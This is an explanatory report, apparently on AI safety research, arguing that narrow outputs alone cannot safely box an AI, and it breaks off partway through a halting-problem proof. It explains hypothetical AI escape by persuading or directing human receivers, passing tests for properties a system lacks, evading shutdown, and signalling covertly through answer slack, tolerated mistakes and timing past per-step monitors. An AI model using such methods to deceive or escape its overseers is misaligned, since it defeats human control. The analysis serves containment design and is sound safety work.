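# Why a Few Output Channels Do Not Make a Safe Box: Action Sequences and the Early AI Escape Scenarios

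## What boxing an AI means, and the argument against it

AI boxing (also called AI containment or confinement) is a way of keeping an artificial intelligence harmless by isolating it and letting it act on the world only through a few chosen outputs. This arrangement is called the box. In the simplest case, a computer sits in a locked room with no network connection and no machinery attached. Someone types a question, reads the answer on a screen, and leaves. Researchers call an AI that only answers questions an oracle.

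Boxing is one of several methods that the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) presents his scheme as a table divided into motivation selection, which gives a system acceptable aims, and capability control, which limits what the system can do whatever its aims. Boxing is listed first under capability control and is described as physical or informational containment that limits a system's sensors and actuators. A discussion of Bostrom's book at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies raises the worry that a computer could send radio signals by moving charge in its own processors, so the room might need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks such signals. Even in a perfectly sealed room, the AI could still communicate through its screen. *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*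 uses the term "output boxing" for the attempt to contain an AI by constraining its outputs, which include what it communicates as well as what it physically does.

Boxing appeals largely because it seems to remove the need to check an advanced AI's aims. Checking them is hard because the AI's inner workings are difficult to read, and it may behave well in a test only because it can tell it is being tested. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, describes the usual hope that a physically isolated and restricted AI will be harmless even if it is "unfriendly", the field's word for an AI whose aims conflict with human interests. Biologists keep dangerous pathogens in sealed cabinets without a complete theory of what each would do outside. A boxed AI differs from a pathogen in that people ask it for advice and act on what it tells them.

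In this report, "simple boxing" means the claim that few or narrow outputs are enough by themselves to make an AI safe. This is a stronger claim than saying that boxes are useful, and the argument below is only against the stronger claim.

### The parts of a box

Suppose the screen in the locked room shows one character at a time. The system emits one output at each *step*. Its *output space* is the set of outputs it can choose from at one step, here the letters, digits and punctuation marks. An output space can be much smaller, such as four buttons, or the words yes and no. A *sequence* is the outputs of many steps, in order. If A is the output space, a sequence of T steps is a list (a₁, a₂, …, a_T) in which every entry comes from A.

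A *high-level action* is something that a whole sequence of outputs does and no single output does. Several thousand characters can make up a working computer program or a letter that hires a builder, but no single character does either. A *policy* connects the two levels. It is a rule that determines the next output from everything the system has seen so far. A policy can be as simple as always pressing the first button. It can also choose each character to form a word, each word to form a paragraph, and the paragraph for what a reader will do with it next week.

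A *receiver* is whatever turns the boxed system's outputs into effects, such as a reader, a machine, a laboratory or a network. The *gatekeeper* is the person who talks with the boxed system and could release it. An *accomplice* is a receiver outside the box, human or machine, that acts on the system's messages. The term does not imply blame, and it includes a technician who follows printed instructions in good faith without knowing what they are for.

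### Five premises

The argument against simple boxing runs as follows.

1. A useful box emits something.
2. Outputs over many steps form sequences, and some sequences have effects that no single output has.
3. Something outside the box turns the outputs into effects.
4. A capable system can predict those effects, and choose its outputs accordingly.
5. The system has some reason to seek effects that its overseers would refuse.

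Where all five premises hold, narrow outputs do not make the system safe, because it can work towards a forbidden effect through outputs that each look acceptable. Simple boxing is a general claim, so one realistic box that satisfies all five premises refutes it. Forecasting that a particular box will fail requires showing that every premise holds for that box, that the system has enough steps, and that the overseers will fail to step in.

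The first premise is nearly true by definition. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes burying the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. An AI kept this way would be safe, but it would not cure any diseases. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) raises the same difficulty in a more technical way, as it explores how to make an AI leave the world almost as it would have been without the AI. To make such a system useful, one of the paper's proposals exempts the content of the output message from the low-impact requirement. The requirement still blocks other routes of influence, which confines the risk to the message, but the message can still be very dangerous.

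Premise 2 is partly mathematical. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even if every answer on a list L is safe, some pairs of answers (members of the set L × L) may not be. In their example, a designer is confident that any message of up to 5 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no choice) is harmless, but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. The designer might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half is within the safety limit, but the full answer is twice as long as any message the designer had reason to trust, and the two oracles could collude if their rewards are not yet settled when they answer. A single oracle that cares about its rewards over many questions is in much the same position as the pair.

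That much is logic, which no experiment could overturn, and how fast the number of sequences grows with their length is arithmetic. Mathematics cannot settle whether any of the longer messages actually does harm, because that depends on who or what receives them. Length matters as well. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) discusses AI agents in general, whose actions may be anything from uttering a word to moving a robot arm. Osogami assumes that each single action is harmless, since developers can identify the harmful ones and remove them beforehand. Combinations of a few actions may carry little more risk, but Osogami does not extend this confidence to sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions. Osogami therefore proposes increasing the permitted length gradually, so that regulators may treat sequences of T actions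 as low-risk where experience shows that all sequences of T − 1 actions have very low risk. The argument against boxing thus has little force when a box gives two or three short answers and then shuts down for good, but it gains force with every further step.

Premise 3 is empirical, and it is about people and institutions as much as about computers. The companion site at If Anyone Builds It describes an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, in the hope that it will supply miraculous new technology through her. For that to work, Alice has to do many things she does not fully understand, since the purpose is to build what no human could have designed. The AI can then act in the physical world through Alice. This argument does not depend on trickery, because following the AI's instructions is her job. Readers often take it as a claim that a clever enough machine could talk any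 gatekeeper into anything, which is likely according to the site, but is a separate claim.

How far premise 3 holds therefore depends on what the box is for. An oracle that designs new machines needs receivers who act on trust. Much less trust is needed if the oracle outputs only mathematical proofs and a separate program checks them line by line, because the program can only accept or reject each proof, though it doesn't limit what people later do with the theorem. The evidence on this premise comes from role-played escapes, measurements of how well AI systems persuade people, and real incidents.

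Premise 4 is easy to confuse with premise 2, but a system may be unable to find a dangerous sequence that exists in its output space. A toddler at a keyboard has the same output space as a novelist but cannot write a novel. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, the oracle chooses from a set of outputs {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}, of which at least one, e, eventually leads to its release. They deliberately assume that the oracle is clever enough to know which one, in order to solve the hardest case first. A design that is safe against an arbitrarily intelligent oracle, they argue, should be safe against a weaker one. That is a sound way to design a safeguard, but it is not evidence that any actual system has this ability. Such evidence has to come from experiments with systems that learn and from what current AI agents manage to do over long tasks.

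### Why a system might seek what its overseers would refuse

Newcomers tend to find premise 5 the least plausible, because they see no reason why a machine that answers questions would want anything else. The standard reply relies on *instrumental goals*, which are things worth having as a means to some further aim. People with quite different plans in life, for example, can nearly all use more money. Similarly, access, computing power, information and not being switched off would help a computer system achieve a great many different aims. Omohundro (2007) gave the idea its best-known form in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that harmless goals do not guarantee a harmless system. Omohundro's "drives" are tendencies that will be present in sufficiently advanced systems unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The word does not imply that these systems have feelings.

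An example from Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, shows that an AI need not be malicious to try to escape. They imagine an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across most mental tasks, whose only objective is a high score in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code, which makes it possible to set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number its four-byte field can hold. But the software that passes scores to the AI may store them in a wider format, in which case the AI could get an even higher score by controlling that software. Having gained so much from crossing one boundary, the AI would have a reason to try the next. It might end up running code on an ordinary server, where it could learn that the internet exists, even though its objective has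 nothing to do with servers. Babcock and colleagues leave open whether harm would follow.

They also write that a system under test would probably find it useful to pass the test (even for a property it lacks), control the test environment, and have some influence on the world beyond it. They say this holds for a wide range of motivational systems, though certainly not all.

That last qualification matters because designers can try to build the exceptions. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer two designs. The first is an oracle that chooses from a short list of permitted answers and tries to maximise only its reward, or score, for the next one. Preparing for later answers would not raise that reward, so the oracle has no reason to spread a plan over many steps. In the extreme version it answers one question with yes or no, and it is hard to see how either word could let it escape. The second design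 is the counterfactual oracle. On most occasions the system shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. On a few random occasions nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic process later rewards the system for how well the answer matches what happened in the world. Only unread answers can earn a reward, so the system gains nothing by manipulating a reader. The design works only for questions that an automatic process can score, and only as long as the system cannot tamper with the scoring.

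These are real limits on the argument, but they also weaken the case for simple boxing. Apart from the single yes or no, both designs rely for their safety on setting the system's goals, and the box was originally attractive because nobody would need to know those goals.

*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on control, includes a more general doubt from the writer Kevin Kelly, who finds it very difficult to imagine how an AI would come to lock its makers out. Kelly argues that if people dislike what their AIs decide, engineers will change the algorithms, and as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted. That was a fair empirical point at the time, but it is harder to make since AI agents got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems in 2026. Experiments and incident records are needed to determine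 whether instrumental reasoning or something simpler explains such behaviour. The theoretical argument makes the tendency plausible but cannot establish how strong it is in a given system.

One can also assume premise 5 without believing it. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, note that even if the thesis about drives is false, it may still give an upper bound on how hard the problem is. Security engineers routinely reason this way when they design a vault to resist a competent thief without first establishing that there is one.

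### Containment as one safeguard among several

None of this is an argument against building boxes. The same *Guidelines* describe containment not as a long-term solution but as a tool for testing systems while researchers develop more robust properties, such as a tendency to help people correct the system's faults, or at least not to resist. Tests need this kind of protection because, as the 2016 paper observes, testing whether a system is safe to test may itself be unsafe.

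The 2016 paper also explains how a container can be worth having when none of its parts is reliable. Defence in depth uses several different mechanisms that overlap, so that a system that broke through one would face another, and detectors between them would alert the developers. Each layer has drawbacks. According to Babcock and colleagues, restricting a system to a small number of multiple-choice answers would stop it from talking its way out, but it would also make the system much less useful and harder to study. They call such measures "heavy" containment and expect developers to accept them only for systems that seem to warrant them.

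An off-switch is another such layer. Brian Clegg, in a review quoted by the reading-group guide, thought Bostrom's book gave too little attention to simply pulling the plug, at the power station if necessary. An off-switch is good to have, but someone must see a reason to use it, and a sequence of individually acceptable outputs may not give them one until late in the sequence.

AI companies have meanwhile moved away from boxing. If Anyone Builds It calls the old picture of the guarded box "rather quaint", given that companies now connect their systems to the internet, email and tools that run code because connected systems earn more. Boxing survives mostly as the sandbox, an isolated computer environment in which developers run or test an AI agent. The difference between simple boxing and layered containment has practical consequences there. A monitor that inspects each output separately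 has the weakness described in premise 2, and the designers of one that inspects sequences must decide roughly how long a sequence it should track.

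## How a few outputs add up to complex actions

A monitor that inspects sequences of outputs has a great many to consider, even when the box is simple. For example, a box might answer 50 multiple-choice questions a day, each with A, B, C or D. Its output space has four members, and each day has 50 steps.

### Counting the sequences

The first answer can be any of four letters, and so can the second, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 possible two-letter sequences. Each further answer multiplies the total by four. An output space A with |A| members allows |A|ᵀ sequences of T steps, so the four-answer box, with 50 answers a day, can produce 4⁵⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, different sequences in one day. Reading them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

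It is often more useful to measure the same quantity in bits. Picking one letter out of four takes two yes-or-no choices (first half or second half of the list, then which of the two), so each answer carries 2 bits and a day's answers carry 100. The general formula is the logarithm of the number of sequences:

log₂(|A|ᵀ) = T · log₂|A|

This is the box's *capacity*, the most information that a channel can carry in a given time. *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) uses the same formula with natural logarithms and calls the result raw capacity. A channel reaches this capacity only if the sender is free to choose any output at every step, but the paper assumes that appropriate responses are far from random, since grammar, logic and physical law all restrict them.

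Over two days, the number of sequences rises to about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, while the capacity doubles to 200 bits. The capacity gives a better idea of how long a message the box could send. A letter of the English alphabet takes about 4.7 bits, so one day's 100 bits are enough for roughly 21 letters.

### What feedback adds

A sequence is a fixed list, but a system that reads a new question before each answer can adjust as it goes. The ways of adjusting are easier to count in a smaller case, where a system chooses between two outputs ten times, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. The system now also sees a light, either green or red, between choices.

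A policy for this system takes one decision for the first output and two for the second, one for green and one for red. By the third step there are four possible colour histories, so the third output takes four decisions, and the tenth takes 2⁹ = 512. The total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 decisions. Each has two options, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits.

| Steps | Sequences | Decisions in a policy | Policies |
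|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 2¹⁰²³ |

*Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (Aras, Dutech and Charpillet, 2007) gives the general rule. If O is the set of possible observations, A is the set of actions and T is the number of steps, the number of decisions is N = (|O|ᵀ − 1)/(|O| − 1), and the number of policies is |A|ᴺ. This growth is called doubly exponential because the exponent N itself grows exponentially with T.

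*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) gets an even larger figure by letting each decision depend on the system's own past outputs as well as on what it has seen. For the ten-step case, that formula gives 349,525 decisions instead of 1,023. But in a policy without randomness, what the system has seen already determines its past outputs. It therefore never encounters most of the extra histories, and a great many of the additional policies behave identically. The smaller count better reflects how many different ways the system can behave.

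With feedback, the system still emits ten outputs per run, which carry at most 10 bits, but it can respond to events and is harder to test. One trial run exercises ten of the 1,023 decisions, and testing all of them would take 512 runs, one for each history of colours. For the four-answer box, with only two possible observations between answers, testing every decision would take 2⁴⁹ runs of a day each.

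But a planner doesn't need to examine the policies one at a time. Aras and colleagues describe each policy as a selection from a pool of sequences, and the pool grows only exponentially. Their method solved a standard two-agent problem with four steps in 72 seconds, while earlier methods had needed several hours. Four steps is still very few, and such methods can't plan exactly over thousands of steps, so a system that acts over long periods has to find its plans another way.

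### Why counting is not enough

Suppose somebody connects the four-answer box to a small robot on an open floor, so that A, B, C and D move it one square north, east, south and west respectively. The box can still produce 4⁵⁰ sequences a day. But the order of the moves doesn't affect where the robot ends up, and after 50 moves it can be on only 51² = 2,601 different squares. If only the final square matters, about 11 of the 100 bits have any effect.

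*More Efficient Exploration with Symbolic Priors on Action Sequence Equivalences* (2021) uses this kind of redundancy by giving a game-playing program information about which sequences have the same effect, so that it wastes less time trying them all. One test was the Atari game *Boxing*, which has 18 actions. Pressing up and right together does roughly what pressing up and then right does. The method helped slightly in *Boxing* and only marginally in *Carnival*, a game with few such equivalences. A count of sequences therefore overstates the number of distinct effects by more in some environments than in others.

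The count of policies has a similar weakness. Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) represent a policy as a tree, with an action at each branching point and a branch for each possible observation. They note that many trees are usually never better than the alternatives, whatever the planner believes about the state of the world, so a planning program can discard them.

A large number of possible output sequences leaves room for complex actions, but a complex action happens only if the system can put outputs together in a useful order and something outside the box responds to them. In the ordinary use of the four-answer box, for example, if each question has one right answer, exactly one of the 4⁵⁰ sequences gets full marks. To a reader who only wants the answers, the other sequences differ only in their mistakes.

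### Building long plans from short routines

*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) calls the high-level actions an agent can produce its *capabilities*. These can change when developers update the agent's algorithms, even if its basic choices, such as keystrokes in a video game, stay the same. Measuring a box's output space when the box is new therefore doesn't show what an improved system could later do through it.

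The standard mathematical account of how actions build up into behaviour comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They work in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, and they call a course of action that lasts for some time an *option*. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set I, the situations in which the system can start it
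- a policy π, which picks the actions while it is running
- a termination condition β, which gives the probability of stopping in each situation

In their example, the option of opening a door is available when there is a door. Its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option ends when the door is open.

An option works in a plan much as a single action does. If a and b are options, doing a until it ends and then b until it ends is a new option, ab. A higher-level policy can choose among options just as a low-level one chooses among actions. For example, travelling to a distant city may include calling a taxi, which includes finding a telephone and dialling each digit, down to the muscle contractions that lift the receiver, but the traveller doesn't think about muscles when deciding whether to make the trip.

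Sutton and colleagues show the advantage with a simulated floor of four rooms, divided into cells. The agent has four actions (up, down, left and right), just as the four-answer box has four letters. Each move goes in the intended direction two times in three, and in one of the other directions otherwise. A fixed list of ten moves would go exactly as planned less than 2% of the time, so the agent needs a policy that chooses each move based on where it is. The researchers then gave it eight ready-made options, two for each room, for walking from anywhere in the room to one of its two exits.

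When the agent planned with single moves, accurate estimates of each position's value spread outward from the goal by one cell per round of calculation. With the exit options, they spread room by room, and the agent had a complete and optimal plan after two rounds. This was a favourable case because the goal was in a doorway. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the exit options alone could not solve the problem, but combining them with single moves gave nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth round.

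Routines can greatly reduce the number of possibilities a system has to consider. Suppose the system in the four-answer box knows eight useful routines of five letters each. Ten routines fill a day, and there are 8¹⁰ ways to choose them, or about a billion, compared with about 10³⁰ ways to choose the letters one at a time. This helps only if the eight routines are the right ones. Sutton and colleagues warn that options can also slow planning, and that earlier research found a similar problem when a system has too many routines to consider.

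Options help a system with limited time find the sequences that matter, but they do not make any new outcome possible. Sutton and colleagues point out that an agent can ultimately do just as well with the basic actions alone.

### Receivers that amplify

The receiver of a signal can supply much of the effort behind a large effect. In December 1995 Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor-in-chief of the French magazine *Elle*, had a stroke that left him able to move only his left eyelid. The Irish Times' *In the blink of an eye* describes how he then wrote a memoir, *The Diving-Bell and the Butterfly*. He woke before dawn to plan and memorise his text. His publisher had sent Claude Mendibil, who arrived at 12:30 and recited the alphabet to him, starting with the most common letters in French. Bauby widened his eye when Mendibil reached the letter he wanted. Mendibil read completed phrases back, and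 Bauby blinked once to confirm them or twice to report an error.

Each letter recited to Bauby acted as a step, when he either gave a signal or did not. But he planned whole paragraphs, and hearing the text read back gave him feedback. Mendibil and the publisher did the rest of the work of turning his text into a book, which was soon selling up to 20,000 copies a day.

The figures usually quoted for this feat are not quite consistent. The Irish Times reports more than 200,000 blinks over two months and a translation of 137 pages. MacKenzie and Ashtiani (2011), in *BlinkWrite*, repeat the number of blinks and add that a typical word took two minutes. But even at 150 words per page, 137 pages hold about 20,000 words, which at two minutes each would have taken more than eleven hours a day for two months. Either Bauby was faster or the work lasted longer. In *On writing like a butterfly*, two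 people who tried roughly the same method reached about one word a minute. At that rate, the work would have taken just under six hours a day. The number of blinks is at least plausible for a text of that length.

Speed is still a constraint. If each of 200,000 signals picked out one of 26 letters, together they carried at most about 940,000 bits. The four-answer box would need nearly 26 years to send that much.

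How much a sender can get through a narrow channel also depends on what information the receiver already has. MacKenzie and Ashtiani built a system for typing by blinking alone. Its software groups the letters on a few virtual keys and supplies much of the spelling by using a dictionary to work out the word. Their 12 participants averaged 4.8 words a minute, nearly ten times the speed usually given for Bauby.

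Mendibil knew that she was taking dictation and wanted the book to succeed. A gatekeeper may not want a boxed AI to succeed, so Bauby's case is evidence of how much a person can communicate with one eyelid, but not of whether anybody would act on what the AI sent. With game consoles, the receiver is a machine, so its willingness to help is not a factor.

At a gaming marathon in January 2014, a device sent button presses to a Super Nintendo console that was running *Super Mario World*. After some odd but permitted moves, the game stopped and the console began to run *Pong* and *Snake*, whose code had arrived entirely through the controller sockets. A flaw in the game let the console treat button presses as program instructions, according to the run's creator on TASVideos (2014), a site for game runs that people prepare in advance with software tools. Babcock and colleagues cite another run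 by the same player that uses the same flaw to finish the game in under two and a half minutes.

According to the creator's figures, eight controllers supplied 16 bits each, for a total of 16 bytes, and the console read them three times per video frame. That makes 48 bytes, or 384 bits, per frame, which the four-answer box would take nearly four days to output. The console shows about 60 frames a second. Once the new program was in memory, the device was no longer needed, and a moderator on the site describes two people playing the new *Pong* against each other.

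Two years later, a player called SethBling did something similar by hand. Fortune (2016) quotes him as saying he put 331 bytes of instructions for the mobile game *Flappy Bird* into the console's memory. Popular Science's *Super Mario and Flappy Bird Hacked Together Into One Game* compares the method to picking letters from a long line with a cursor, except that each "letter" was a position in one Super Mario level and stood for a byte. According to Kotaku, this took less than an hour on an unmodified console with an accessory for connecting extra controllers. The four-answer box could send those 331 bytes, or 2,648 bits, in 26 and a half days. The true total was somewhat higher because he first had to enter a short program to load the rest.

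Both feats depended on a flaw in the game and on people who had studied its inner workings closely. Without the flaw, even a long sequence of button presses would only play *Super Mario World*. But the controller had the same buttons in 2014 as in 1990, when the game came out, and no one could have learned from the number of buttons that pressing them in the right order would make the console run *Pong*.

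### Approving each step

Overseers can check every output before it leaves the box and still miss harm that comes from a combination of outputs. If S is the set of outputs they approve, checking each of T steps guarantees only that the whole sequence belongs to Sᵀ, the set of all T-step sequences of approved outputs. The box is safe only if Sᵀ contains no harmful sequences, and nobody can establish that by looking at S alone.

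Railways had this problem long before computers did. A lever that switches the track is safe to pull on its own, and so is a lever that sets a signal to "go", but pulling both can send one train into another. Nineteenth-century engineers responded with interlocking, a mechanism that stops a signalman from pulling dangerous combinations of levers. Interlocking can check combinations because a junction has a fixed layout, so engineers can work out in advance which ones are dangerous.

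With the four-answer box this is much harder. Suppose that one of the day's 4⁵⁰ sequences is harmful and that the overseers somehow know which. If they can only approve or forbid letters question by question, they have to forbid one of that sequence's letters at some question, which rules out a quarter of all the sequences, all but one of them harmless. If the forbidden letter is the right answer, the box can no longer answer that question correctly.

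A monitor that remembers earlier answers can do better, because it can let a sequence run and refuse only the step that would complete it. But it must recognise early enough where the sequence is heading, because a reader who has received 49 letters of a 50-letter instruction can usually guess the last one.

Knowing both the current output and the current situation may not be enough either. Sutton and colleagues note that the options for picking up an object and for putting it down can require different actions in the same situation, because the right action depends on which option is under way. Two quite different plans can also share many steps, and a reviewer who sees only one of those steps cannot tell which plan it belongs to.

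### One choice, and the problem of slack

None of this applies to a system that makes one choice and then stops. Suppose the four-answer box answers a single question and shuts down for good, and people have already decided what they will do in response to each letter. Perfect foresight would then let the system pick the outcome that suited it best, but only from the four available. The "low-bandwidth Oracle" described in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which must choose from a short list of permitted answers, relies on this limit.

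The limit holds for any number k of options, but only if people fixed the options. If C means "build the machine in the attached plan", and the system wrote the plan, the plan is also an output and the system is choosing among more than four things. The limit also doesn't make the options harmless, so the people who write them must be willing to accept the worst one. It also applies only to a single use. Three questions with four options each allow 64 possible sequences of answers, and if people let earlier answers influence what they do later, they have to consider 64 possible outcomes.

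Boxes that answer many questions face a different constraint, which is that they are supposed to be right. A system that must give the correct answer every time has no freedom to send anything else. It can signal only through *slack*, the freedom that remains when several outputs would be equally acceptable to its overseers. Suppose that 45 of the day's 50 questions have one acceptable answer and the other five have two equally good ones. The system then has 2⁵ = 32 acceptable sequences to choose from instead of 4⁵⁰, and it can send 5 bits a day instead of 100. If sₜ is the number of acceptable answers to question t, the daily total is

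log₂ s₁ + log₂ s₂ + … + log₂ s₅₀

This is a severe restriction, since sending SethBling's 331 bytes at 5 bits a day would take almost a year and a half. A receiver would also have to know which questions to look at and how to read them, which is why security researchers, who call such unintended routes covert channels, pay attention to both the sender and the receiver. Still, the slack adds up to 1,825 bits over a year.

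Slack can also be larger than it looks, because overseers rarely insist on perfection. Suppose each of the 50 questions has a single right answer, but the overseers tolerate one mistake a day. The system can answer every question correctly, or it can choose one of 50 questions to get wrong and one of three wrong letters to give. That makes 151 acceptable sequences, or about 7.2 bits, which is more slack than five questions with tied answers provide. Tolerating two mistakes gives more than 13 bits. The calculation assumes that the overseers can tell a right answer from a wrong one, but people often consult an oracle because they can't. When they have no way to check an answer, all four letters are equally acceptable to them, and the question carries its full 2 bits.

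## What security theory and formal proofs say about limiting outputs

Computer security researchers were studying messages hidden in narrow channels long before AI boxing became a research topic. Lampson posed the original problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner.

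### Confinement and covert channels

Lampson calls a program confined if it cannot transmit information to any program except the one that called it. A confined program may still crash or give useless answers. Lampson separates leaks from bad answers because a customer can produce a bad answer as evidence, while a leak usually leaves no sign that it happened.

A program could leak data by writing it to a file for its owner to collect. It could also use the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy and the amount charged can encode a message. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much stronger measures. The least obvious route is the program's effect on the computer's speed. By switching between heavy calculation and reading from disk, the program slows other programs by varying amounts, and a second program run for the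 owner can time the delays. The signal is noisy, but a suitable code can carry the message reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

Lampson calls the bill a legitimate channel because people intend it to carry information, though not the customer's secrets. The delays are a *covert channel*, which nobody intended to carry information. In a boxed AI, the answers on the screen are a legitimate channel, and the time the system takes to produce them is a covert one. Hardware can also leak information. Researchers recovered a secret cryptographic key from video of a smart-card reader's power light, filmed by a security camera 16 metres away.

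Forbidding the program to call any other program would confine it, but Lampson calls this rule "quite impractical" because even ordinary requests to the operating system can carry a signal. The alternative is masking, in which the customer decides in advance what goes into each channel. The customer can work out the bill from published specifications, and the operating system can hold the program to an agreed pattern of activity by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk reads. The four-answer box could similarly show each answer exactly one minute after the question, so that the delay carried no information.

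Masking does not work for the answers themselves, because people who could decide the answers in advance would not need the box. Confinement does not restrict the answers either. Lampson's program may send its caller anything, because the data belongs to the caller and the danger is that it leaks to third parties. In AI boxing, the overseers worry about what reaches the caller, so a perfectly confined AI could still print instructions that its reader should not follow.

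### Measuring leaks instead of abolishing them

Masking a program's signals can mean running it slowly, which also slows it for honest users. Lampson mentions limiting the capacity of the covert channels as a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage. Engineers also have to find a channel before they can close it, and Lampson expected no rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

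The US Defense Department put numbers on this approach in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of December 1985, known as the Orange Book. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gives these thresholds:

| Capacity of the channel | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | "High"; a system holding classified data should not contain it |
| 1 to 100 bits per second | Sometimes impractical to remove; the system should be able to record its use |
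| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings; the system should still be able to record its use |
| Under 0.1 bits per second | Acceptable in most settings, with no need for records |

The top figure was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as an ordinary device could display it. Slow channels were tolerated because they were so deeply built into existing systems that slowing them further would have been expensive and would often have made the system worse for its legitimate users.

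The four-answer box's full output of 100 bits a day is very low by these standards, less than one eightieth of the guideline's threshold for keeping records. But the Orange Book was written for computers that hold many classified files, and a low rate is less reassuring when the secret is short. At one bit per second, a 256-bit cryptographic key takes just over four minutes to leak.

Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, objected that slowing a leak only postpones it. They described a channel that carries one bit about every 17 minutes and gets a quarter of the bits wrong. A spy who wants the answer to a single yes-or-no question can receive it repeatedly and, after about five hours, be 99% confident that the majority answer is right. Proctor and Neumann would tolerate slow leaks only in special cases, such as battlefield information that stops being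 secret before it gets out. Otherwise they wanted designers to eliminate covert channels by building systems from processors that each handle only one level of secrecy, even though such systems would be somewhat less efficient.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, doubted that designers could ever eliminate them from many practical systems. A database that confirms each update is more reliable than one that does not, for example, but a program that controls the timing of the confirmation can signal with it. They also show that capacity alone can mislead. In their example, the first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the capacity is

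lim (n → ∞) n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0

Yet this zero-capacity channel can deliver a 4-bit message in 15 units of time. Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It sets how many bits a system may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy.

Adding noise is one way to reduce capacity, but another of their examples shows how much it can slow legitimate updates. In a shared database where every user can veto an update, one user can signal to another by vetoing or not vetoing. If there are 13 other users and they never veto anything, the channel carries one bit per attempted update. If each user vetoes one update in ten at random, the capacity falls to about 0.15 bits per attempt, but a legitimate update then takes nearly five attempts on average. If each user vetoes three in ten, the capacity falls to about 0.005 bits per attempt, and a legitimate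 update takes about 211 attempts on average.

A daily limit on the bits that leave a box is of little use without some idea of how short a harmful message could be. That length depends on the receiver. If engineers have agreed to restart a damaged reactor whenever the box answers "yes", one bit is enough to cause harm.

### Useful answers are leaks too

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered an ideal box, a simulated world inside a computer from which nothing leaks out. He concluded that such a "leakproof" box is impossible, or at least pointless. This is premise 1 in another form, since merely observing the AI lets some information out.

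That much is hard to dispute, but Chalmers also concludes that a superintelligence that wants to leave its simulated world almost certainly will, because it can work out which messages would lead people to release it. This stronger conclusion does not follow from leakage alone. Someone who looks through a window at a light that is either red or green receives one bit, which is hardly enough to convey an argument for opening the door. The stronger conclusion depends on how much information gets out, how well the system can predict its readers, and what the readers are able and willing to do.

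Chalmers adds that a box must also keep information from getting in. A system that knows nothing about human psychology has little basis for predicting how people will react to it, although the design of its simulated world might still reveal something about the designers. Unlike restricting outputs, restricting inputs directly weakens premise 4. It also makes the system much less useful, because an AI that knows nothing about people cannot give them much advice about medicine or law. Developers of today's language models have done the opposite and trained them on enormous quantities of human writing. Chalmers still recommends starting in virtual worlds, which are almost certainly safer than giving early systems physical bodies, and expects the method to work better for early systems than for a superintelligence.

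An oracle is a compromise between sealing an AI off and letting it act freely. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed methods of controlling an oracle and found that even this narrow approach poses considerable challenges. They judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, also writing in 2012, treated AI boxing as a version of Lampson's confinement problem and tried to specify what an AI could safely communicate. The *Guidelines* by Babcock and colleagues, who include Yampolskiy, summarise his proposals: a classification of communication by how much information it shares, a protocol intended to prevent hidden messages, and a category of "safe questions". Roughly, a safe question is one that people could answer without a superintelligence, and whose possible answers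 would all affect humanity about equally. That excludes most questions for which anyone would want a superintelligence. The *Guidelines* call this work encouraging but leave for future research the question of how much information an AI can communicate while security remains at its maximum.

### What the halting problem rules out

A perfect harm-checker would remove the need for this compromise, because overseers could allow any program it classified as harmless. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca and colleagues, shows that no such checker can exist for programs in general. The proof relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

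Suppose that some procedure could always tell whether a program would harm people. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program that does the following:

1. It runs T on I.
2. If T finishes, it does something harmful.

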